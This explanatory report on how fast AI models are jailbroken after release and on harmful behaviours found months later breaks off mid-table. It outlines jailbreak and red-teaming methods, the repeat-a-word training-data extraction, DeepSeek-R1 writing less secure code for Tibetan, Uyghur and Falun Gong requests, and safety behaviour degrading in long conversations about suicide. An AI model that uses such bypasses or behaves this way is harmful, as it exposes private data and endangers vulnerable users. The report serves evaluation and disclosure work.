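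Greater capability alone doesn't make a model much harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The relationship had an R² of 0.097, meaning capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies described the trend as positive but small compared with the 40-fold difference between the paired tests.

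The competition data measure how often existing attacks succeed, not how long a new one takes to find, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the competition data fit AISI's conclusion that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its safeguards. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its developer doesn't improve the monitors too.

AISI credits much of the progress to added layers of protection, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and to finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster. As of the December 2025 report, though, AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

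### Testing GPT‑5.6 Sol before launch

They did so again in 2026 with GPT‑5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT‑5.6 models. OpenAI had already run an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, equivalent to 80 years on a single chip. With the best jailbreak from this search, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test despite the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none with the same jailbreak. Four private organizations also attacked the model over more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

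AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of their testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model looked for software weaknesses and developed exploits, and they appeared to leave its skills intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A fix evidently delays the next jailbreak less if that jailbreak can closely resemble the last one.

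AISI's experts had information that ordinary attackers lack. They could read the reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block an answer, and they knew the exact wording of its policy. They could also see immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt.

An ordinary attacker may learn only that an attempt failed, which can make an attack take much longer. Guessing a password of eight lowercase letters can take 209 billion tries if the attacker learns only that each guess is wrong. If the attacker also learns which letters are correct, 26 tries are enough, starting with all *a*'s, then all *b*'s, and so on. Attacking a language model is less orderly, but feedback raises *s* for the same reason. The experts would probably have needed longer without their special access.

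OpenAI may also review, restrict or ban an ordinary attacker's account if its activity crosses the company's risk thresholds, which reduces *m*, the number of attempts a day. But there are many more people outside AISI than inside it, and they have no deadline.

OpenAI has since made the model itself more resistant. It reports that GPT‑6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. The share that Astra does not refuse is about a fifth of Sol's. If the success rate of new attacks fell by the same factor, five hours of expert work would become about 25, or three working days. That would be an improvement, but one determined expert could still find a jailbreak. The actual change could be larger or smaller, because the safeguards around the model also matter and new attacks may not resemble those in OpenAI's tests.

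### What an automated search costs

Expert hours capture less of an attacker's effort when software does part of the searching. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For such attacks, the cost of the search is a better measure of effort than expert hours.

In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal attack on each of four models. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks down into building blocks, built a toolkit that recombined them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. The estimates assume that the attacker has the same toolkit.

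It cost $58 to develop an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, and $24 to develop one for cybersecurity alone. Developing an attack on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or for GPT‑5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their approach would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

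Like the limits that a clean record puts on *p*, the $14,000 figure comes from a search that found nothing and applies only to that kind of search. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker and held back some attacks. For some models, jailbreaking expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

AISI broke GPT‑5.6 Sol within hours, but the model withstood FAR.AI's search. This is partly because AISI's experts had inside access and could invent new methods, and because OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks they reported before launch. A skilled attacker might also cost less than the automated search. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's figure.

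Many attackers don't care which model they break, as long as it is capable enough. If one refuses, they can switch to another, so their cost is that of the cheapest jailbreak among all sufficiently capable models. In FAR.AI's tests, that was $24 for cybersecurity, and the strong safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol did not raise it.

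## Jailbreaks claimed within hours or days of release

People claimed jailbreaks within hours or days of at least four major launches between August 2025 and September 2026. People who announce a jailbreak usually give the time since launch, and that figure then appears in headlines. They seldom say how many hours of work the jailbreak took.

| Model and release date | First public claim | Who made it | What they showed | Who checked it |
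|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, August 5, 2025 | August 6 | Pliny the Liberator | Screenshots of instructions for methamphetamine, a nerve agent, Molotov cocktails and malware | No check reported |
| GPT‑5, August 7, 2025 | Within a day | NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail; low scores against more than 1,000 attack scenarios | No check reported |
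| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | June 10 | Pliny the Liberator | Screenshots about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation | Anthropic, which disputed the claim |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | June 12, after a report to the US government on June 11 | Amazon researchers | Several software flaws, one with code to exploit it | Anthropic and an outside expert, who both thought it minor |
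| GPT‑6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | Within 24 hours, reportedly | An unnamed researcher | Not reported | No check reported |

Reports of these claims can give wrong dates. Gülen (2025), in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, gives August 7 as the release date of the gpt-oss models, but also reproduces an August 6 post in which Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, claims to have jailbroken them. OpenAI had released the models on August 5.

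The claim about GPT‑6 Astra comes from AGI Agent's *LLM Daily* (2026), a newsletter that links to a Reddit discussion and a LinkedIn post. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms the release date.

### What "jailbroken in N hours" measures

N is the number of hours between a model's official launch and a public post claiming a jailbreak. Finding the jailbreak may have taken less time, because people need time to write up what they found, or more, because some of them had access before the launch. N is also the fastest time among everyone who tried, for whichever forbidden request someone first got the model to answer.

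Suppose a model refuses requests in twenty subjects, and people try to jailbreak all of them at once. On average, nineteen of the subjects would each take 1,000 hours to jailbreak, and the other would take one hour. The first success then comes after about 59 minutes on average. If the developer makes the nineteen strong subjects ten times harder to jailbreak, the first success comes after about 60 minutes. Both versions would be reported as jailbroken in about an hour, although the second is much safer in nearly every subject.

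OpenAI said that testers had spent about 5,000 hours attacking GPT‑5, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. At least three groups still claimed a jailbreak within a day of the release. OpenAI may have known of weaknesses and released the model anyway, so these claims don't show that the testers missed anything. In OpenAI's own results, GPT‑5 did about as well on a standard jailbreak benchmark as two earlier models, o3 and GPT‑4o, which gave little reason to expect that quick claims would stop.

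### The claims about GPT‑5 and the gpt-oss models

All three groups that announced GPT‑5 jailbreaks were security companies, which benefit from being first. NeuralTrust reported getting instructions for a Molotov cocktail in three messages, and Tenable reported getting them in four. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored how well the model resisted them. OpenAI told SC Media that it was continually improving its safeguards, without confirming or denying the claims.

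SPLX's scores for GPT‑5 depended heavily on the system prompt. Without safety instructions in the prompt, the model scored 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety. With basic instructions, it scored 43.4% and 57.1%. A claim that somebody has jailbroken "GPT‑5" can therefore refer to a model without safety instructions, which few ordinary users use.

Pliny's claim about the gpt-oss models covered more dangerous subjects, including the nerve agent VX. It also fits the pattern of attackers reusing old methods, since Gülen reports that Pliny's basic approach was the same as for GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1. According to Gülen, Pliny had by then been jailbreaking nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days for about a year and a half. OpenAI had opened a $500,000 contest to find new risks in the gpt-oss models, but Pliny published the result instead of submitting it.

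These were open-weight models, so OpenAI could not rely on refusals to keep them safe. Before release, it retrained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version was below its threshold for high risk. If so, bypassing the refusals added little danger in those two fields.

For the same reason, a claim about Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 doesn't belong in the table. According to The Insider, the creator of a tool that removes refusals told the Financial Times that he had removed Gemma 4's within 90 minutes of its release. He did this by changing the model itself, not by finding an input that gets past its safeguards.

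The 90-minute figure is his own, but it is plausible. The newspaper's journalists used the tool on Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without special hardware. By the author's count, people had already made more than 3,500 altered models with it. The 90 minutes therefore mostly reflect how soon somebody downloaded Gemma 4 and ran an existing program, rather than anything specific to the model.

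### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also gave a small group of trusted partners a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 therefore had classifiers that blocked risky requests, and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered those requests instead.

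Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5 within 48 hours of the launch. A reader linked to the post in a comment under *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026). The number in the link encodes the time of posting and corresponds to June 10. Pliny published screenshots and the model's supposed system prompt.

Anthropic disputed the claim, telling SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Some may have come from Opus 4.8 after a classifier blocked the request, though Anthropic is not reported to have said so. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, and had not overcome the separate classifiers. The company also reviewed recent use and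 found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get truly dangerous content.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "jailbreak". Anthropic reserved it for inputs that defeat the core safeguards and give real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In the broader sense, talking a model out of a refusal can also count as a mild jailbreak. About two weeks after the launch, Schneier, a well-known security expert, wrote that the safeguards against cyberattacks had failed within days, and did not mention that Anthropic disagreed.

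The finding that led to the model going offline came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon shared a report with administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests on its own initiative or at the government's request, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

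On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control order, according to a company statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

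The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often than before.

### Was the Amazon bypass minor?

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This gives it a safety margin, because a request that gets past them is still unlikely to be dangerous. The company considers Amazon's bypass minor because it worked only on requests within this margin.

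Its main evidence is a comparison with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and says the company did not pay her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In an account Willison quotes, she says the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws, and that their successful requests were ones that people who defend software make every day. Techzine, a technology news site, also called the bypass minor at most, but acknowledged knowing few specifics.

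The administration was concerned about what the model could do. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, because the same technique might also get Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model can. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order if it had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

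Testing Amazon's technique on flaws that other models cannot find could settle much of this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes used the flaws already in the report. Anthropic also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

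The evidence favors Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or people it consulted, and the government's order contained no technical details. Amazon's demonstration does not seem to justify cutting off every user for more than two weeks. A short suspension would be easier to defend as a precaution while nobody knew what else the technique could do.

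### Five questions to ask about a claim

The Fable 5 case shows why readers can tell little about the danger from the word "jailbroken" alone. It helps to know which category of request the model answered, whether the method is universal and repeatable, whether anyone independent has checked it, and how severe the result is.

| Claim | Category of request | Universality | Repeatability | Independent check | Severity |
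|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, Pliny | Drugs, weapons, malware | Several subjects, no systematic test reported | Unknown | None reported | Unknown, since nobody is reported to have checked the instructions |
| GPT‑5, NeuralTrust and Tenable | Molotov cocktail | One kind of request | Two companies got similar results | None reported | Low |
| GPT‑5, SPLX | Security, safety, business alignment | Many different attacks, not one method | Scores for each category | None reported | Unclear from the scores |
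| Fable 5, Pliny | Cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives, manipulation | Several subjects, but disputed | Unknown | None; Anthropic checked it | Low, according to Anthropic |
| Fable 5, Amazon | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Worked on several flaws | Moussouris, at Anthropic's request | Low for the flaws shown |
| GPT‑6 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None reported | Unknown |

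None of these claims established a universal jailbreak. Repeatability is hard to judge because a screenshot shows only that a jailbreak worked once, perhaps after many failed attempts.

Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can obtain the method. If an attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the rating is 0 regardless of the other factors.

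The same output can therefore be severe one year and trivial a few years later. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have rated as severe if no other tool could. Today it would rate 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By the same reasoning, instructions for a Molotov cocktail add little to what a library offers. Amazon's finding would also rate at or near 0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

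Anthropic drafted this scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after its dispute with the government, and it had an interest in a standard that would have made its own case look mild. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) welcome the scale but object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rules, and have an incentive to understate their severity. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first version of a common framework. This would at least make the ratings easier to compare, but someone other than the developer would still have to apply it.

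### Which claims and launches are missing

Early jailbreak claims seem to concentrate on weakly defended subjects. Two of the GPT‑5 claims concerned Molotov cocktails, and Anthropic says both Fable 5 claims fall outside the content its classifiers mainly target. This fits AISI's finding that the same model can be much easier to jailbreak on one subject than on another. Pliny's gpt-oss screenshots may be an exception, if the nerve agent instructions in them were real.

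But these claims are few, and they leave out many of the serious jailbreaks. Posting a Molotov recipe carries little risk, but a responsible researcher who finds a way to get help with a chemical weapon will not publish it. FAR.AI, for instance, held back some of the attacks it found in July 2026. Public claims would therefore look mild even if people found severe jailbreaks as quickly as mild ones.

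Lists of launch-day claims miss jailbreaks that are reported privately to developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants must sign agreements not to disclose their findings without permission. Several other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

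Launches without a quick jailbreak claim also go unrecorded, because people rarely report that a model hasn't been jailbroken. If 40 models come out in a year and people claim quick jailbreaks of ten, a list of claims will contain only those ten, and a reader could conclude that every model is jailbroken quickly. To estimate the true share, somebody would have to list all the launches first and then search for claims about each one. Even then, finding no claim about an obscure model could mean that nobody tried to jailbreak it.

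When attempts to jailbreak a model fail, the hours people spent trying also need to be recorded. On June 30, 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for it. The public had been able to use the model for less than four days of that time.

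## Behaviors that surfaced months after release

People start looking for jailbreaks the day a model comes out, but other behaviors have gone unreported for months or years in models that millions of people used. Some were triggered only by inputs that few users ever typed. Others occurred with ordinary inputs but in unusual circumstances, such as a very long conversation. Still others happened all the time, but each output looked acceptable, and the problem was only visible across many outputs.

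### Rare inputs: glitch tokens

Language models process text as *tokens*, most of which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's GPT‑2 (2019) and GPT‑3 (2020) use the same list of 50,257 tokens. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported that more than a hundred of these tokens made the models behave bizarrely. ChatGPT answered "distribute" when they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp". A version of GPT‑3 responded to other such tokens with insults or with claims that it couldn't hear the user.

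They found this while studying something else. They were grouping tokens by the numbers a model uses to represent them, and the same strange strings kept turning up near the centers of the groups. They found no explanation on the web, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings and got nonsense. They then asked GPT‑3 to repeat every token on the list. This and a second round of tests with ChatGPT left 374 suspicious tokens, of which they considered about 133 "truly weird". The others were mostly fragments that the model completed, such as "bsite", which it repeated as "website".

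About one token in 380 was a glitch token, so a test of 1,100 random tokens would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. But users don't pick tokens at random, and few have any reason to type "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. Commenters on the original post traced it and several other glitch tokens to a forum where members count upward together, one number per comment. The text used to build the token list probably included such pages, while the text used to train the models mostly did not. That would have left the models with a token for each name but almost no training on it.

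Somebody had probably run into the fault before. The name of the Reddit bot TPPStreamerBot contains a glitch token, and the bot's creator commented that an earlier text generator had also behaved oddly with that name. One strange reply was not enough to show that the token list was at fault.

The post on glitch tokens appeared on February 5, 2023, according to LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023), 67 days after ChatGPT launched but about four years after GPT‑2 came out. The longer figure is fair because GPT‑2 had the fault too. Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) that the smallest version of GPT‑2 could repeat only 18 of 85 glitch tokens, compared with 82 of 100 ordinary words.

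By February 14, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. Later that year, however, GPT‑4 still garbled "davidjl", apparently part of another Reddit counter's username, as Willison noted. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presented a way to detect such tokens automatically in many models, so developers can now look for them before release. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes a study by Li and colleagues that covered 182,517 tokens in seven models. The problem persists, since *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair for models that are already trained.

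### Rare inputs: repeating a word forever

Milad Nasr and his colleagues were working on another paper when Nasr noticed, on July 11, 2023, that ChatGPT behaved strangely if a prompt repeated the word "poem". When they asked it to repeat "poem" forever, it did so several hundred times and then began producing other text. Some of that text came word for word from its training data, including a real person's email signature with contact details.

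*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports extracting over 10,000 different memorized passages from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries. More than 93% of the passages came out only once, which suggests that the model had memorized far more than was extracted. Of the outputs checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorized personal information.

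The usual test for memorization had missed this almost completely. Researchers prompt a model with random snippets from the internet and check whether it continues with text from its training data. When Nasr's group collected 50 million tokens from ChatGPT this way, only 0.02% belonged to a copied passage of at least 50 tokens, compared with over 5% in the strongest version of the new attack. A developer who had run only the usual test would reasonably have concluded that training the model to be a well-behaved assistant had solved the problem.

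Even a user who happened to ask the model to repeat a word endlessly might have seen no training data, because the result depended on the word. Asking for "company" produced 164 times as much training data as asking for "know", and words made up of several tokens never worked.

Those who did trigger the behavior would have had trouble recognizing it, because an advertisement or a legal notice after hundreds of "poem"s looks like gibberish from a malfunctioning program. To show that the passages were copies, the researchers compared them with nine terabytes of text from the web. Even the researchers didn't understand what they had found until July 31, almost three weeks after Nasr first saw it. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users at the time. The group guessed in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* that people had spent over a billion hours with it, but as far as they could tell, nobody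 else had noticed the behavior.

If the weakness was there from the launch on November 30, 2022, Nasr came across it after 223 days. OpenAI received a draft of the paper after 273 days, and the public learned of it after 363, on November 28, 2023. OpenAI then started flagging requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its terms, 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. The researchers had warned that such a block would stop only this attack, because the model would still have memorized the text and a different prompt might bring it out.

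### Rare inputs: political words in coding requests

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Journalists immediately asked it about Chinese politics, and by January 28 the Guardian had written about its trouble answering questions about Tiananmen Square. The public did not hear until September that political words in a prompt might also affect the code the model wrote.

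The security company CrowdStrike set out to test whether DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code depending on whom the code was for, which should have made no difference. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied that detail. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt didn't say whom the code was for, compared with 27.2% when it was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

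A programmer in Tibet could not have discovered this from a few answers. Assuming the mention of Tibet never removed flaws, seven out of ten flawed answers would have been flawed without it. Reliably telling a flaw rate of 27% from one of 19% takes about 400 answers with the mention and 400 without. This behavior is therefore also a pattern across many outputs, and the rare input determines where it appears.

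The flawed code could also look finished. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community, with user accounts and an admin page. The model produced a working site, but anyone could open the admin page without logging in. CrowdStrike found severe flaws every time it repeated the request, and much milder ones when it asked for a football fan club's website instead.

The Tibet figure is not strong evidence. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details and collected 250 answers for each. If the baseline also consisted of 250 answers, a difference this large would appear by chance in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four times in 120. The baseline is also uncertain. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* put the rate for standard requests at about 23%, based on the results reported in September. CrowdStrike also used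 another language model to judge the code, and that model was right about 91% of the time in a sample of 85 answers. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference, but CrowdStrike doesn't report whether the political words influenced the model's judgments.

CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote significantly less secure code when requests mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The overall finding is more convincing because the effect appeared for several related groups. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, which Western models almost never did. Anyone who tried would have seen a refusal after about two requests. But refusals fit what people already knew about Chinese models, so they had no reason to check the code that the model did write.

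The Washington Post reported CrowdStrike's experiment on September 16, 2025, according to Stratfor's *DeepSeek's Chatbot Writes Code With More Security Flaws for Politically Sensitive Groups* (2025). CrowdStrike published a detailed account on November 20. Meanwhile, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, found that downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January. Those downloads would have done little to reveal the pattern, because people who run their own copies don't send their results to DeepSeek or anyone else who could compare them.

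### Rare circumstances: long conversations

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to direct people who mention suicide toward help. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that these safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

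OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about this weakness, but gave no date. It published the account because of what it called recent heartbreaking cases of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises. A few weeks earlier, it had admitted that GPT‑4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In this case, ordinary use did expose the problem, because people came to harm and others found out.

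Conversations about suicide are a small share of ChatGPT use, but there are many of them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. With 700 million weekly users and 2.5 billion messages a day, as in mid-2025, that would be about a million people a week and more than a million messages a day. OpenAI hasn't published how many of these conversations were long or how often the safeguards failed in them. But at that volume, the first failure would have happened soon unless failures were extremely rare.

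Short test conversations cannot reveal this kind of weakness, however many there are. Suppose a safeguard fails in one of 10,000 replies during the first hundred exchanges of a conversation, and in one of 100 replies after that. Testers who collect 100,000 replies, each in a new conversation, will see about ten failures, but they will see about 500 if the replies come from 500 conversations of 200 exchanges each.

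These conversations are also hard to find in ordinary traffic. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, a million messages include 500 of them. A detector that correctly classifies 99% of messages with such signs and 99% of those without would flag 495 of the 500, along with about 10,000 harmless messages. Fewer than one in twenty flagged messages would show signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI compares this problem to medical testing for rare diseases.

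By October 2025, OpenAI had built a test set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and it estimated that its latest models stayed reliable in over 95% of them. It has since described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In 2026, OpenAI reported that giving the model summaries of earlier warning signs had improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. It still called risks that become clear only over time a difficult, long-term challenge.

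Problems that appear only in rare circumstances can still be discovered quickly. The Claude Code bug that affected only sessions idle for more than an hour lasted 15 days before Anthropic fixed it. Programmers often leave sessions idle, and they complain when their tools get worse. People in crisis are much less likely to report a problem with the assistant.

### Patterns across many outputs: goblins

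With GPT‑5.1, released in November 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins more often in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming.

OpenAI found the first clue while investigating the model's verbal habits, after users complained that its tone was too familiar. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. They found that use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI didn't consider this alarming at the time.

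An individual user could hardly have measured such a change. OpenAI hasn't published the underlying rates, but if "goblin" used to appear in one of every 10,000 replies, a user who read 20 replies a day would have seen the word about every 500 days before the change and every 180 days after it. At those rates, an analyst would need about 100,000 replies from each version to detect the increase reliably, a number ChatGPT produces in a few seconds.

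The data needed to detect the habit therefore existed almost as soon as the model was released, and the delay occurred because nobody had thought to count mentions of goblins. A program could count every word automatically, but many counts change for good reasons, such as people asking about pumpkins every October. Even among the animals that OpenAI checked later, raccoons and pigeons were part of the habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

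In early 2026, users and OpenAI noticed a larger increase with GPT‑5.4. A second analysis found the habit concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in training that personality, and retired the personality in March. But the next model, GPT‑5.5, had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it had the habit too.

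OpenAI's employees noticed the mentions of goblins immediately when they tested GPT‑5.5 in Codex, the company's programming assistant, and OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning such creatures. Users had also posted on X about software bugs that the model called goblins, including one "goblin with a flashlight", according to Futurism's *Creature Feature*. Wired reported on the instruction on April 28, 2026, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. OpenAI published its explanation the next day, between five and six months after the launch of GPT‑5.1.

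OpenAI had known of the increase since November but had no reason to take it seriously until the spring. Ordinary use produced the complaints and gave one researcher a hunch, but only a deliberate count showed that there was a pattern.

### Does scale bring rare behaviors to light?

Most of these behaviors had probably occurred many times before anybody identified them, even though ChatGPT had less traffic in 2023 and many copies of DeepSeek-R1 run unobserved. At ChatGPT's present traffic, even the rarest behavior will generally occur before long.

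Problems were seldom discovered just because they occurred. Ordinary use clearly led to the discovery of the weakness in long conversations, and it helped reveal the goblins. Researchers found the glitch tokens and the memorized text by following up strange results while working on something else. CrowdStrike found the flawed code because it suspected political bias and tested for it.

The searches were also small and inexpensive. CrowdStrike sent 30,250 prompts to each model it tested, about as many as ChatGPT received every second in mid-2025. Rumbelow and Watkins could test the whole token list with about 50,000 prompts, and the attack on ChatGPT cost $200, apart from the computing needed to check the results. Any large developer could have run all of these searches before release if someone there had thought of them.

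As with jailbreaks, how long these behaviors take to be discovered depends more on how often someone thinks to test in the right place than on how much the model is used. Having more users does speed discovery when a failure causes visible harm.

These cases show that a serious weakness can go undiscovered through several months of heavy use, even when an easy test would have found it. They don't show that ordinary use usually fails to reveal problems, because they include only behaviors that took a long time to discover and leave out those that users reported within days, such as GPT‑4o's flattery.

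| Behavior | What was rare | Shipped | First noticed | Developer knew | Became public | Public's latency | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | Input | 2019 in GPT‑2; November 30, 2022 in ChatGPT | By January 2023 | By February 14, 2023 | February 5, 2023 | About 4 years for GPT‑2; 67 days for ChatGPT | Research on another question |
| ChatGPT repeating its training data | Input | November 30, 2022, if present at launch | July 11, 2023 | August 30, 2023 | November 28, 2023 | 363 days | Research on another question |
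| DeepSeek-R1's less secure code | Input, and a pattern across outputs | January 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | September 16, 2025 | About 8 months | Deliberate search |
| Safeguards weakening in long conversations | Circumstance | Unclear; early 2023 at the earliest | Not reported | Not reported | August 26, 2025 | Up to about 2½ years | Use, including cases of serious harm |
| Goblins | Pattern across outputs | November 2025, possibly earlier | November 2025 | November 2025 | April 29, 2026, though some users noticed earlier | 5 to 6 months | Complaints from users, then a deliberate count |

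## Why an occurrence may go unnoticed

A behavior can occur a hundred times a day for months without a single report. Each occurrence reaches the developer only with the noticing probability *q*, so with *v* messages a day and a chance *p* per message,

reports per day = p × q × v

and the mean wait for the first report is 1/(pqv) days.

The earlier behavior, which occurs in one of every 10 million messages, would occur 100 times a day on a service with 1 billion messages a day. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the developer receives a report only once every 100 days on average, so the behavior will have occurred about 10,000 times before the first report.

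The first report comes after 1/*q* occurrences on average, regardless of traffic. With ten times as many messages, it would come sooner, after 10 days on average, but the fault would still have occurred about 10,000 times by then and affected just as many people.

### The parts of q

*q* is the product of four probabilities: that the problem is visible in the output, that the user judges it to be wrong, that the user reports it, and that someone who can act on the report reads it. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

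The table compares four problems that each occur 100 times a day. The percentages are invented, and the chances of reporting and reading are the same for every problem so that the other differences stand out.

| Problem | Visible in the output | User judges it wrong | User reports it | Someone reads the report | q | Mean wait for first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | 100% | 90% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 111 | 1 day |
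| A subtly insecure line of code | 100% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 days |
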